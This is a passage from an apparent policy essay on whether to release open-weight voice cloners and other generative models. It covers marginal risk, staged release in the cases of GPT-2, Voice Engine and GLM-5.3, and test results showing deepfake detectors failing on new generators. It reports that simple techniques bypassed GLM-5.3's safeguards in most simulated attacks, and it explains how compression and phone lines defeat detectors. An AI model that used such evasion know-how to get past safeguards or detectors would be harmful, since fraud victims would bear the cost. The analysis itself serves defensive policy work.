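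The essay also acknowledges that monitoring hosted models is useful, because an account's whole history is easier to judge than a single request. In 2024 its two authors could find little reliable evidence of how well this monitoring worked, because companies disclosed so little about it.

### When detectability would count

On this view, unreliable detection is a reason to withhold a model only if a detector would have prevented the harm and the fraudster has no adequate substitute for the model.

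Suppose fraudsters use a new voice cloner, which no detector recognises, in 100 successful phone frauds. In 80, an older model that detectors also miss would have worked just as well. The other 20 depended on the new model. If only five of those 20 calls passed through a bank or phone with a detector installed, making the new model detectable would have prevented at most five frauds.

The substitute has to be equally hard to detect. If banks had installed detectors that caught every existing voice cloner, a new model that evaded them would add risk because it was harder to detect, even if its voices sounded no better.

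The argument from substitutes had a clear test case in March 2024. OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which cloned a voice from 15 seconds of audio, but gave access only to selected groups because of the risks. VoiceCraft, which needed three seconds, had been released with its weights eight days earlier. The Decoder, a technology news site, argued in *Open-source voice cloning model "Voice Craft" steamrolls over OpenAI's ethical concerns* that OpenAI's caution made little sense once a comparable model was free to download. The argument is persuasive about OpenAI's decision, but it would have done less to justify VoiceCraft's release if no earlier open model had existed.

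Kapoor and colleagues also object to watermarking duties that hold the original developer responsible for whatever later users do. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) proposes that legal duties should match what each party knows and controls. On that principle, the law could reasonably require a developer to include a watermark in the published version, but not to guarantee that it stays in every copy.

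### From the 2024 federal report to the 2026 letter

The American government adopted much of this reasoning in 2024. President Biden had ordered a study of open-weight models in October 2023, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, carried it out. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that the evidence could not definitively show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA recommended leaving developers free to publish model weights while the government monitored the risks and prepared to restrict models if the evidence changed.

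The finding has little bearing on voice cloning. The study covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, whereas the larger version of VoiceCraft has 830 million. NTIA also measured added risk against a baseline of existing technologies that included models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and therefore small open voice cloners. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

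The industry restated the case on 24 July 2026 in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that 25 companies signed at first, including Nvidia and Microsoft. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic had not signed, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By September, Slater counted more than 250 signatories besides Nvidia and Microsoft. All four members of the coalition that fought California's licence-revocation rule have signed.

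The signatories argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and free customers from depending on a single supplier. They admit "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they ask lawmakers to avoid premature restrictions and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". Many of them have a commercial interest in the outcome. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the original 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, and that the letter followed reports of a renewed push in Washington to ban Chinese models.

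The letter's main security argument comes from cybersecurity, where defenders can use attackers' tools to find and repair their own weaknesses. The letter does not mention voice cloning or watermarks, where this argument is weaker. An open voice cloner helps researchers build detectors, but having one does not make a pensioner harder to deceive.

### Small increases that add up

The most serious objection to the marginal-risk method is that small increases in harm can add up over many releases. Suppose voice-cloning fraud costs a country £100 million a year, and a regulator permits any model that raises current losses by no more than 5 per cent. Fifteen releases that each add 5 per cent would raise annual losses to about £208 million, although every one passed the test. If the regulator had instead capped annual losses at £120 million, it would have refused the fourth release.

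How much harm a release appears to add depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and notes that developers are inconsistent about which they use. With the second baseline, each release makes the next one look safer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing a developer's new open model with its previous one as "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy", because nobody can withdraw the earlier model if the comparison proves mistaken.

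Competition makes the problem worse. If two companies are about to publish similar voice cloners, each can truthfully say that its release changes nothing because the other's is coming. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which generally favours measuring added risk, warns that companies could behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how one company lowering its safeguards could lead many others to do the same.

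Supporters of the method reply that critics misread the word "marginal". In an exchange with readers on AI Snake Oil, the method's designers explained that it means risk compared with the alternatives, not low risk, and that they want developers to assess it in advance. Supporters also note that the method permits other baselines, so an assessor can measure from a fixed year. They argue that if a new model is no more useful to a fraudster than the old ones, releasing it adds no risk, and neither does releasing many such models.

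That last reply is sound, but newer models are often better than older ones. In VoiceCraft's listening tests, people rated its clones 4.34 out of 5 for similarity to the real speaker. XTTS v2, a popular earlier model that anyone could download, scored 3.44, and genuine recordings scored 4.44. These scores don't measure how many more victims a better clone would deceive, but the gap between the two models makes it hard to treat them as interchangeable.

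A further reply is that defences also improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues, calls for a stable limit on tolerable risk for the reason the example illustrates, but adds that stronger defences could keep the added risk low even as models improve. In the example, banks would roughly cancel the increase if they cut losses by 5 per cent after each release. Comparing one model with the last cannot show whether they can do so, because that depends on the banks and telephone networks.

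The objection therefore rules out only the convenient version of the method, in which a developer compares its model with just the latest rival. A sound assessment would report both the change since the last comparable release and the total change since a fixed date.

### Who should have to prove what

Requiring evidence of added harm before restricting a model puts the burden of proof on those who want the restriction. Kapoor and colleagues take this position, recommending research first and further intervention only if the research reveals a significant added risk. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* defends it on practical grounds, arguing that open developers who face vague standards and uncertain liability have no clear way to comply and may stop publishing.

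But the evidence may come too late to be useful. NTIA acknowledged that proof of a risk might emerge only after developers had built or released the models that caused it. For example, the study of child abuse imagery that passed all six steps traced most of the computer-generated material to the Stable Diffusion family of image models and found that users had disabled the watermark. The models' weights had been public since August 2022, so nobody could recall them by the time the harm was clear. According to Bengio and colleagues, modified open image models had become the most common tools for making such material by November 2025.

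If developers instead had to prove that a release would do no harm, none could do so. The requirement would also harm some people in ways that later permission could not repair, since someone who loses their voice this year cannot wait five years for the evidence.

It makes more sense to divide the burden according to who can obtain the evidence. Before release, a developer can compare its voice cloner with those already available, measure how often current detectors miss each one's output, and publish the results. This costs little compared with training, and nobody outside the company can do it as early. Banks, telephone companies and the police have the records that could show whether cloned voices cause losses and whether a detector would have prevented them. Tse and colleagues suggest the most demanding checks for releases that surpass the best closed systems and simpler checks for models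 well behind them. A voice cloner that matched older open models in both quality and detectability would then need little further justification, while one that was clearly better or harder to detect would need much more.

Until such evidence exists, any mistake mainly harms fraud victims and everyone who has to check calls more carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that defences outside the model place a large burden on the rest of society, and they think developers have a moral duty to share it because they profit from the beneficial uses. They also say that the law has no tool to make developers pay. Such a tool would be especially hard to devise for a free voice cloner, whose developer may earn nothing from it and cannot tell which copy a fraudster used.

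## The case for staged and partial release

A developer who cannot tell whether a new model will increase harm can give a few people access first, or publish some parts and withhold others, and study the results before releasing more. Publishing the weights is irreversible, so these earlier steps are worth the delay only if they produce evidence that could change the decision.

### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

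OpenAI ran the best-known trial of this idea in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2. It had built four versions of different sizes, and it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. As Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues recount in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it published the smallest first:

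- February: 124 million parameters
- May: 355 million, with a collection of sample texts from all four versions
- August: 774 million
- November: 1.5 billion, with a detector for its output.

The sample texts let researchers train detectors on the largest model's output six months before OpenAI released the model itself. The developer of a voice cloner could do the same by publishing generated clips before releasing the weights.

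OpenAI also gave four research groups early access to the larger versions, either under a non-commercial agreement or through a secure interface. Cornell University studied how readily people believed the output, and the University of Oregon studied its biases. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still worked after the model was trained further on a particular subject. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute examined how terrorists might use the model. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, and every extra partner made a leak more likely.

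Some of this work did affect the decision. The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the models' news stories out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small gain between the last two made it more inclined to publish the full model. But it had already released the 774-million version, which had brought the larger gain in credibility.

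OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but no sign that they were building anything, and the talk had declined by mid-May. It could not see what governments or sophisticated criminal groups were doing in private.

### A detector that fell short

The detector that OpenAI published in November identified the full model's text with about 95 per cent accuracy, in a test with equal numbers of human- and machine-written passages. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. This gap makes a large difference to the number of false alarms. If a platform checks a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds correctly flags 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flags 49,500 human-written ones. At 99.9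 per cent, it correctly flags 9,990 and wrongly flags 990.

The 95 per cent figure also depended on how OpenAI trained the detector. Some versions were about 99 per cent accurate on text generated under one setting but only about 50 per cent accurate, no better than chance, on text the same model generated under another. Training on more varied text largely fixed this, but OpenAI still expected detection to become harder as models grew.

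OpenAI concluded that platforms should combine the detector with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as how fast an account writes or how many accounts share an internet address. It also acknowledged that publishing the detector would help people evade it. If a regulator had required the accuracy that OpenAI thought necessary, OpenAI could not have published the full model.

Middlebury's work suggested a more modest use for a weak detector. An existing tool caught only a small percentage of the text from Middlebury's adapted versions of GPT-2, but it almost never flagged human writing. If such a tool catches 2 per cent of an operation's posts, it has about a 98 per cent chance of catching at least one of 200 posts, assuming each detection is independent. That could expose a propaganda campaign, but it would do much less for a grandmother who receives one call.

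### What the delay achieved

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a replica but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. By November other organisations had released larger language models, so the last stage of OpenAI's release was more useful as practice than as protection against misuse. OpenAI said it was keeping to its timetable to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

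Later writers have judged the episode mostly by its intentions and influence. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It recommends that outsiders audit a model during a staged release, and that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Otherwise, researchers who rely on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

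Irene Solaiman, who led the GPT-2 report and later joined Hugging Face, found in her 2023 review that staged release had provoked debate but that some researchers still recommended it. She also found that developers, especially large companies with powerful models, closed or limited access to their language models more often after GPT-2. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as the start of OpenAI's retreat from fully open releases. People who value openness have reason to worry, since a developer that gets used to delaying releases may stop releasing models openly altogether.

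None of this shows that the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI saw little misuse before the final release, but that could be because staging worked, because GPT-2 was not much use to criminals, or because the criminals who used it went undetected.

### What to release, when and to whom

Developers can vary more than the size of the model they release. Partway through GPT-2's staged release, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) described a wider range of options, using voice cloning as its running example. Kapoor and colleagues later judged that the paper only partly assessed added risk, but its main purpose was to describe the options.

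A developer can choose whether to release a finished program, weights, code, training data, or a paper with more or less detail. It can give access to anyone, to applicants it approves one by one, or to organisations that have passed an audit. It can also decide when to release by setting a date in advance to give others time to prepare, reviewing the risk every two months, or waiting for an event such as another group publishing the same technique. Waiting for another group to publish suits a developer that does not want to be first but sees no point in being the only one to hold back.

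Timing matters because of what Ovadya and Whittlestone call an access ratchet. A new technique becomes a lasting problem once criminals hear of it, find a practical way to use it, and learn that using it is worthwhile. Each of these steps is hard to reverse. By 2019, Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expressions in video, had existed for three years, but its creators had not shared their code and no one had turned it into an easy-to-use product. A cautious developer can do the most before criminals find a practical way to use a technique. Voice cloning is already past that point, since several capable models are free to download.

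They also list four safeguards for systems that can impersonate people:

- getting the consent of the person whose voice or face the system copies
- not trying to defeat detectors
- adding watermarks
- keeping a central record of everything the system makes.

Developers satisfy detectability here by not working against detectors, even if no detector succeeds, which is much less than Knott and colleagues asked of them four years later. Ovadya and Whittlestone considered none of the four sufficient alone. The voice-cloning company Lyrebird, for example, made users read particular phrases aloud so that they could not just upload a recording of somebody else. A company can enforce that rule on its own servers but not on a downloaded copy.

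Partial release has its own weakness, called the composition problem. Two pieces of research that seem harmless separately can be dangerous together. A developer who withholds one component has to consider what others have already published and what they might publish later.

Solaiman distinguishes between the model itself, the material outsiders need to assess its risks, and the material they need to rebuild it. The categories overlap, but a developer can often release the material for assessing risks while withholding the model. For a voice cloner, that could mean publishing test results and a large set of labelled clips. Detector makers could then report how much of the output their tools miss while the developer still controls the weights. They would need time, because serious research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

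### How developers have released voice cloners

OpenAI released its speech model Voice Engine one use at a time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company developed the model in late 2022 and began showing it to policymakers in the summer of 2023. In September it used the model for ChatGPT's spoken replies, with voices recorded by professional actors. In November it let other companies use six preset voices in their software. It waited until March 2024 to let a small group of partners create custom voices, and it did not publish the weights.

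The partners had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used it. It hoped the preview would encourage banks to stop using voices as proof of identity and speed up work on tracing where recordings come from. This last goal was the closest OpenAI came to citing detectability, but it did not say that it was withholding the model because detectors missed its output.

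Microsoft removed VibeVoice code after release because of how people had used the model. Withholding a component before release at least avoids distributing the first copies.

Zyphra's *ZONOS2* announces the unstaged release of an eight-billion-parameter voice cloner, a predecessor of the phone-sized model described earlier. The weights and code are public, and the licence permits commercial use. The company also hosts the model and offered it free for a promotional period. In the announcement, Zyphra does not mention a watermark, a detector, a consent check or the possibility of misuse. It demonstrates the model with voices labelled Trump, Obama and David Attenborough, beside clips from competing systems. The comparison includes an ElevenLabs clip for Attenborough but none for either president. Zyphra does not explain why, but a hosted service such as ElevenLabs can refuse to copy particular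 people.

None of these developers treated detector accuracy as a test for release, so they did not disagree about how accurate a detector has to be. VoiceCraft came closest to addressing the question, and it cited the lack of good detectors as a reason to publish, so that more people would work on them.

### Four dimensions and three zones

In 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.AI proposed a more systematic way to choose between full, staged and no release. In their framework, Tse and colleagues ask assessors to consider four things together:

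- the deployment environment, meaning where people will run the model and what oversight exists there
- the threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm with it
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do once a skilled person has modified it
- societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

The first three factors together determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release creates more risk than the society can absorb. Deciding whether it has crossed requires judgement, because the framework assigns no numbers to any of the factors.

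The authors divide potential abusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and organisations with resources like the original developer's. They stress that these groups interact, since an ordinary user can download a model once a professional team has removed its safeguards and posted the result. An assessor therefore has to judge a watermarked voice cloner partly by what happens after one capable person publishes an unmarked version.

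The assessor then puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, even modified versions pose an acceptable risk, and the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further safeguards, so the developer restricts access or proceeds in stages, for example by hosting the model while it evaluates a weight release or by admitting only vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong there, hosting sites and other defenders must deal with the consequences.

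Tse and colleagues list the lack of enforceable labels on AI-made content among the misuse risks of open weights. They argue that unlabelled output makes deception easier and harder to trace. But their framework sets no minimum detection rate for any zone. It also covers only general-purpose models near the frontier of capability, so a dedicated voice cloner appears to fall outside it, however convincing its output.

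An assessor could still use the method for speech. A voice cloner whose output current detectors miss might be tolerable where banks confirm large payments by calling a known number, but not where they accept a familiar voice. A developer can open a hosted service in one country first, but published weights can be downloaded in both kinds of places on the same day, so a developer who releases them has to consider the least prepared places as well as the best prepared.

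### GLM-5.3: a two-week delay

The framework's own example of staging is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, a language model with strong hacking skills. When Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access in controlled settings first. Z.AI then gave customers hosted access and published the weights last. It delayed the weights because of the risk of cyberattacks, and detectability played no part in the decision.

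Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI says in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that, as far as he knows, no Chinese lab had publicly justified holding back weights on safety grounds before this delay. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, so Wagner is not a neutral observer.

It also lasted only two weeks, the bottom of Solaiman's range for serious research. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary controls with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. According to Axios, Z.AI acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

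Anthropic's tests of the published model, reported by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated attacks. Anthropic sells competing models, but the finding is consistent with Z.AI's own framework, which states that a small amount of further training can undo an open-weight model's safety training. Two weeks of strengthening such safeguards would have done little to stop a determined attacker. The more lasting benefit was that security partners had time with the model before everyone else.

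### When to move to the next stage

A delay with a fixed end date gives people time to prepare, but it works as a test only if a bad result can stop the release. OpenAI said in August 2019 that a partner's findings or malicious use of the third GPT-2 model could change its plans for the fourth, but it did not say how much misuse would be enough to change them.

Developers still have no agreed answer. Thinking Machines, the company of former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, published two open-weight language models in 2026. Its later policy statement, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, proposes that developers choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. Defenders would get access first, then vetted researchers, who could study the model's inner workings. The public would get access next, through a service that the developer monitors, and only then might the developer publish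 the weights. The developer could stop at any point.

One intermediate step is a hosted service that lets customers train a model further without downloading it. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in this step, but the idea has merit for speech models. A university could adapt a hosted voice cloner to a neglected language while the provider kept its logs and could close accounts. The university would still depend on the provider, which many supporters of open weights want to avoid.

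Thinking Machines leaves open what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should pause a release, and how to measure whether society is ready. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which also proposes tiers for open-weight models, objects that people often treat openness as a goal in itself even when nobody has shown how to achieve it safely. Staged release can have the same fault if it has no rules for stopping, because each stage then becomes a formality before the weights can be downloaded.

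The developer of a voice cloner could set such rules before the first stage. It might run the model as a hosted service for six months, supply detector makers with clips, and ask them to publish their error rates on compressed telephone audio. It could also count attempted frauds on its own service. If detectors improved and abuse stayed rare, it would publish the weights. If detectors didn't improve, it would have to decide whether that mattered, given the models fraudsters already had. Detectability would then inform the decision without being an absolute condition for release, but the plan works only if the developer is willing to stop.

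### When somebody else publishes

Ovadya and Whittlestone recognised that cautious developers face a defector problem, since a group that ignores an agreement to hold back can gain an advantage over those that keep it. Restraint can fail even if nobody seeks an advantage. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgement, the group will take harmful steps too often, because the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for all of them.

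In their model, a release has a true value to society, which may be negative. Each developer's estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the release would do harm, let p be the probability that one developer's error is large enough to make it look beneficial. With N developers whose errors are independent, the probability that at least one publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If ten developers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly publishing a harmful voice cloner, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Having more developers can offset the benefit of each being more careful. If fifty developers each have a 2 per cent chance of making the mistake, the chance of a wrongful release is still about 64 per cent. The number of developers matters for speech because a university team or a small company can build a competitive model.

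The assumption of independent errors probably makes these figures too high. Developers encounter the same research and arguments, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten always erred together, the risk would be 10 per cent rather than 65. Commercial pressure raises the risk, because a company that profits from a release has a reason to overestimate its value to everyone else.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. Members of the group can share their information and discuss it. They can discount their own optimism by considering why everyone else with the same option has declined it. Or they can leave the decision to the group or an institution, even if they privately disagree, a policy the authors summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought".

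The two student replications of GPT-2 illustrate the first remedy and its limits. Discussion persuaded Leahy to hold back, but the Brown students published a similar model anyway. OpenAI had trouble even finding out who was working on a replica, because research groups usually keep unpublished work private.

The curse does not show that any particular release is harmful, because the model is built on the assumption that the true value is negative, which is what people dispute about open voice cloners. If the value is positive, everyone benefits when a single publisher ignores the others' caution. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, makes this case and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. People who need a synthetic voice, for example, may benefit when one developer in ten releases a cloner that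 the others would withhold.

### What delay can still buy

Even if somebody will eventually publish, the cautious developers may affect when that happens. Suppose that each of the ten has a 10 per cent chance of publishing in any given year, spread evenly over the year. The first release would then come within about eight months in half of all cases, and the chance of two full years without one would be only 12 per cent. If all ten published at once, there would be no delay. Ovadya and Whittlestone likewise answer people who call restraint futile by arguing that slowing the spread of a technique can leave enough time to build defences.

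A recent case from cybersecurity suggests how long such a delay might last. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders, but not the public, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself. Fasano and colleagues say the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had comparable models. They say such models had arrived by September, citing GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download. By Anthropic's own account, the head start lasted about five months.

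Voice Engine is a less encouraging example. OpenAI had been showing policymakers what cloned voices could do for at least six months before VoiceCraft's weights became public, and it urged banks to stop accepting voices as proof of identity, but it could not make them stop. A software company can repair a reported flaw, but a bank that drops voice checks has to move millions of customers to another method, and families have to learn not to trust a familiar voice.

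Delaying a release has some value even if nobody uses the time to prepare, because any fraud that depends on the new model starts later. If fraudsters can commit the same fraud with last year's model, the delay does not postpone it, and lawful users wait for the new model without any benefit.

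## How far detectors lag behind new generators

A head start helps detector makers only if they can catch up before it ends. Passive detectors, which look for traces in the content alone, usually do badly on generators that appeared after the detectors were trained. Recent test results differ on how badly they do and how long the gap lasts.

### Why a new generator escapes an old detector

A passive detector learns whatever separates authentic from synthetic examples in its training data. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) reports that the best speech detectors rely on faint flaws in the sound wave. These flaws come from particular components of a generator, such as the one that produces the final waveform. If the next generator uses a different component, its output may have flaws that the detector hasn't learned to find.

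Detectors learn some cues that have nothing to do with how fakes are generated. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, tested a video detector called Skyra. It caught 34 per cent of one generator's fakes when they varied in length, but 96 per cent when the same generator made them all about five seconds long. In the data released by Skyra's developers, a length of exactly five seconds was correlated with whether a clip was fake. When Liang and colleagues replaced the time stamps with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, Skyra's average accuracy across nine generators fell from 68.5 to 54.4 per cent, not much better than guessing.

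Small changes to a generator can also defeat detectors trained on its output. King describes research in which this happened to some detectors. The problem matters more for open-weight models, because anyone can alter them. King thinks developers can probably make detectors robust to changes of that size, but expects new methods of synthesis to remain a problem.

*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz, 2025) uses the term "coverage debt" for the gap between the conditions a detector faces and those in its training data. A speech detector has to cope with different combinations of phone, room, language, generator and codec (the software that compresses sound for transmission). With 20 phones, 10 kinds of room, 10 languages, 50 generators and 9 codecs, there are 900,000 combinations, and one more generator adds 18,000. Nobody can collect recordings for all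 of them, and a fraudster needs only one that the detector handles badly.

The multiplication overstates the problem if a detector can apply what it learns in one condition to others. Berisha and colleagues doubt that it can do this well, because the differences between real and synthetic speech vary from one condition to the next. But some recent detectors do generalise. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) describes a detector trained only on open data. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common, averaged about 1.5 per cent across 14 speech test sets. An average over known test sets does not show how the detector performs in its weakest condition, though, and an attacker would look for that condition.

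Telephone lines make detection harder because they discard part of the sound. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flaws in generated speech fall disproportionately between 4 and 8 kilohertz and that lossy compression damages them. A traditional phone line carries only about 0.3 to 3.4 kilohertz, so a detector on that line, such as a bank's, never receives that band. Newer mobile calls carry sound up to about 7 kilohertz, so they keep more of the band.

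Reposting has a similar effect on video. Liang and colleagues simulated it by compressing clips, shrinking the picture and making other routine changes. Before these changes, five configurations of detectors specially trained on synthetic video caught 46 per cent of the fakes on average. Afterwards they caught 1.4 per cent, because they classified almost everything as authentic.

### Tests on images and video

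In February 2026, Ren, Zhou and colleagues published the broadest recent test of image detectors, *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*. They ran 23 versions of 16 free detectors on images from 291 generators, without retraining the detectors or adjusting their thresholds. The study left out commercial detectors, and Ren and three of the co-authors work at a company, Scam.ai. The best detector averaged 75 or 78 per cent accuracy (the paper gives both figures), and the worst averaged 37.5 per cent.

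Detectors' average accuracy fell from about 79 per cent on generators from 2020 and 2021 to about 38 per cent on those from 2024. A few detectors remained nearly perfect on many recent generators, while many others failed almost completely. Some of the failures came from thresholds set too high, since several detectors gave fakes higher scores than authentic images but not high enough to flag them. An operator with suitable examples could fix this by adjusting the threshold, without building a new detector.

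For video, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen authentic video. Guessing scores 50 per cent. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on 2,420 clips made with seven recent generators and 271 authentic clips. The fakes each show one person speaking to a camera, a press room or an interviewer. One detector scored 94.3 per cent on an earlier set of face swaps and talking faces but 49.8 per cent on the new clips, where the best of the nine scored 69.7 per cent. All nine were trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, so the test shows how detectors perform when their training data isn't updated, not the best a current detector could do.

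Liang and colleagues built a larger test, RA-Bench, from 1,830 authentic clips of wars, disasters and other public events. They gave nine generators the first frame of each clip and a description of the scene to produce 16,056 synthetic versions. Seven conventional detectors had averaged 84 per cent AUROC on earlier tests. On RA-Bench, their averages for individual generators ranged from 44 to 57 per cent. With thresholds set to flag 5 per cent of authentic clips, the detectors caught about 5 per cent of the fakes, roughly the share that random flagging would catch.

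People did somewhat better than detectors, but not well enough to rely on. In a study by Shykula and colleagues, about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips and recognised 52.6 per cent of the DF26 fakes and 76 per cent of the authentic clips. In the RA-Bench study, reviewers correctly identified synthetic clips 60.3 per cent of the time, but they also called authentic footage synthetic 22.8 per cent of the time. Sound or knowledge of the speaker might have helped in either study.

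Software can sometimes find traces that people miss. The volunteers recognised as fake only 25 per cent of the clips that one open generator, LTX 2.3, had made from a starting image. They called authentic clips fake about as often, so they were effectively unable to tell the two apart. Three detectors scored between 79 and 84 per cent AUROC on the same generator. In RA-Bench, however, the hardest clips for people were often hard for software too. Five reviewers all judged 633 synthetic clips to be real, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general-purpose model in the test, detected only 34 per cent of them.

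### Are open generators harder to detect?

If openness caused the lag, detectors should do better on closed generators than on open ones, and the two video studies allow that comparison. The DF26 rows below cover only clips made from a text description, because Shykula and colleagues did not make image-based clips with the closed generators. The averages weight each generator equally.

| Test | Measure | Open generators | Closed generators |
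|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Average AUROC of seven detectors | 54.6% | 48.7% |
| Liang and colleagues | Synthetic clips that people recognised | 68.6% | 52.9% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Average AUROC of nine detectors | 59.4% | 49.6% |
| Shykula and colleagues | AUROC of the best detector | 70.9% | 75.6% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Synthetic clips that people recognised | 46.7% | 64.4% |

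On average, the detectors did worse on the closed generators in both studies, though the best detector in DF26 did not. People found the closed generators' output harder to detect in one study but easier in the other. For two models from Alibaba, which one was harder to detect depended on the detector. One detector scored 59 per cent on the open Wan 2.2 and 88 per cent on the closed Wan 2.6, while another scored 93 per cent on the open model and 72 per cent on the closed one.

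Similarly, in the image study, detectors recognised on average only about 18 to 24 per cent of images from the closed generators Firefly v4, Imagen 4 and Midjourney v7, and 21 per cent from Flux Dev, whose weights are public. But they recognised 73 per cent from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022. A generator's age seems to affect detection more than whether people can download it.

Keeping weights private would therefore not be enough to make passive detection work. A hosted provider can recognise its output in other ways, such as through logs and watermarks, but a detector that relies only on traces would still miss much of it. These tests used generators as their developers supplied them, so they do not show how much harder an open model becomes to detect after a user has modified it.

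### Speech detectors and the best commercial results

Berisha and colleagues reanalysed tests of a strong speech detector on more than 160 synthesizers from 2019 to 2024, paired with nine collections of authentic speech. Errors were fairly low for synthesizers released up to 2022 but rose sharply for those from 2024. They rose most when the authentic speech came from meetings, interviews or social media, and least when it came from people reading aloud. A fraud call is much more like a conversation than an audiobook, so scores on read speech probably overstate how well a detector would work at a bank.

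The strongest counter-evidence comes from a leaderboard that the evaluation company Podonos has run since May 2026. It tests detectors on 4,524 short English clips, half authentic and half generated by about 25 speech systems, including ElevenLabs and the open-weight F5-TTS and Chatterbox. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, report that their company's detectors each made three errors in October, an accuracy of 99.93 per cent. Thirteen of the 28 detectors ranked reached at least 95 per cent.

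Neural Defend wrote this account of its own success, but Podonos scored the answers against labels it keeps private. Some paid detectors made many errors. A system from Reality Defender wrongly flagged 53.7 per cent of the authentic clips it accepted for analysis, and Hive's missed 30.5 per cent of the fakes. Most of the downloadable detectors performed close to chance, but one, pellav2, was 95.8 per cent accurate.

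The 99.93 per cent figure does not show how well the detector would work on a bank's phone lines. The authentic clips are recordings of people reading aloud, taken from public collections that developers often use for training. Podonos has prepared versions that imitate telephone calls, but had published no results for them by the end of October. It also does not publish results for each generator, which might have shown whether open voice cloners are harder to detect than closed ones. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* warns that the test covers only English and will need to keep pace with new generators.

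### How quickly detectors recover

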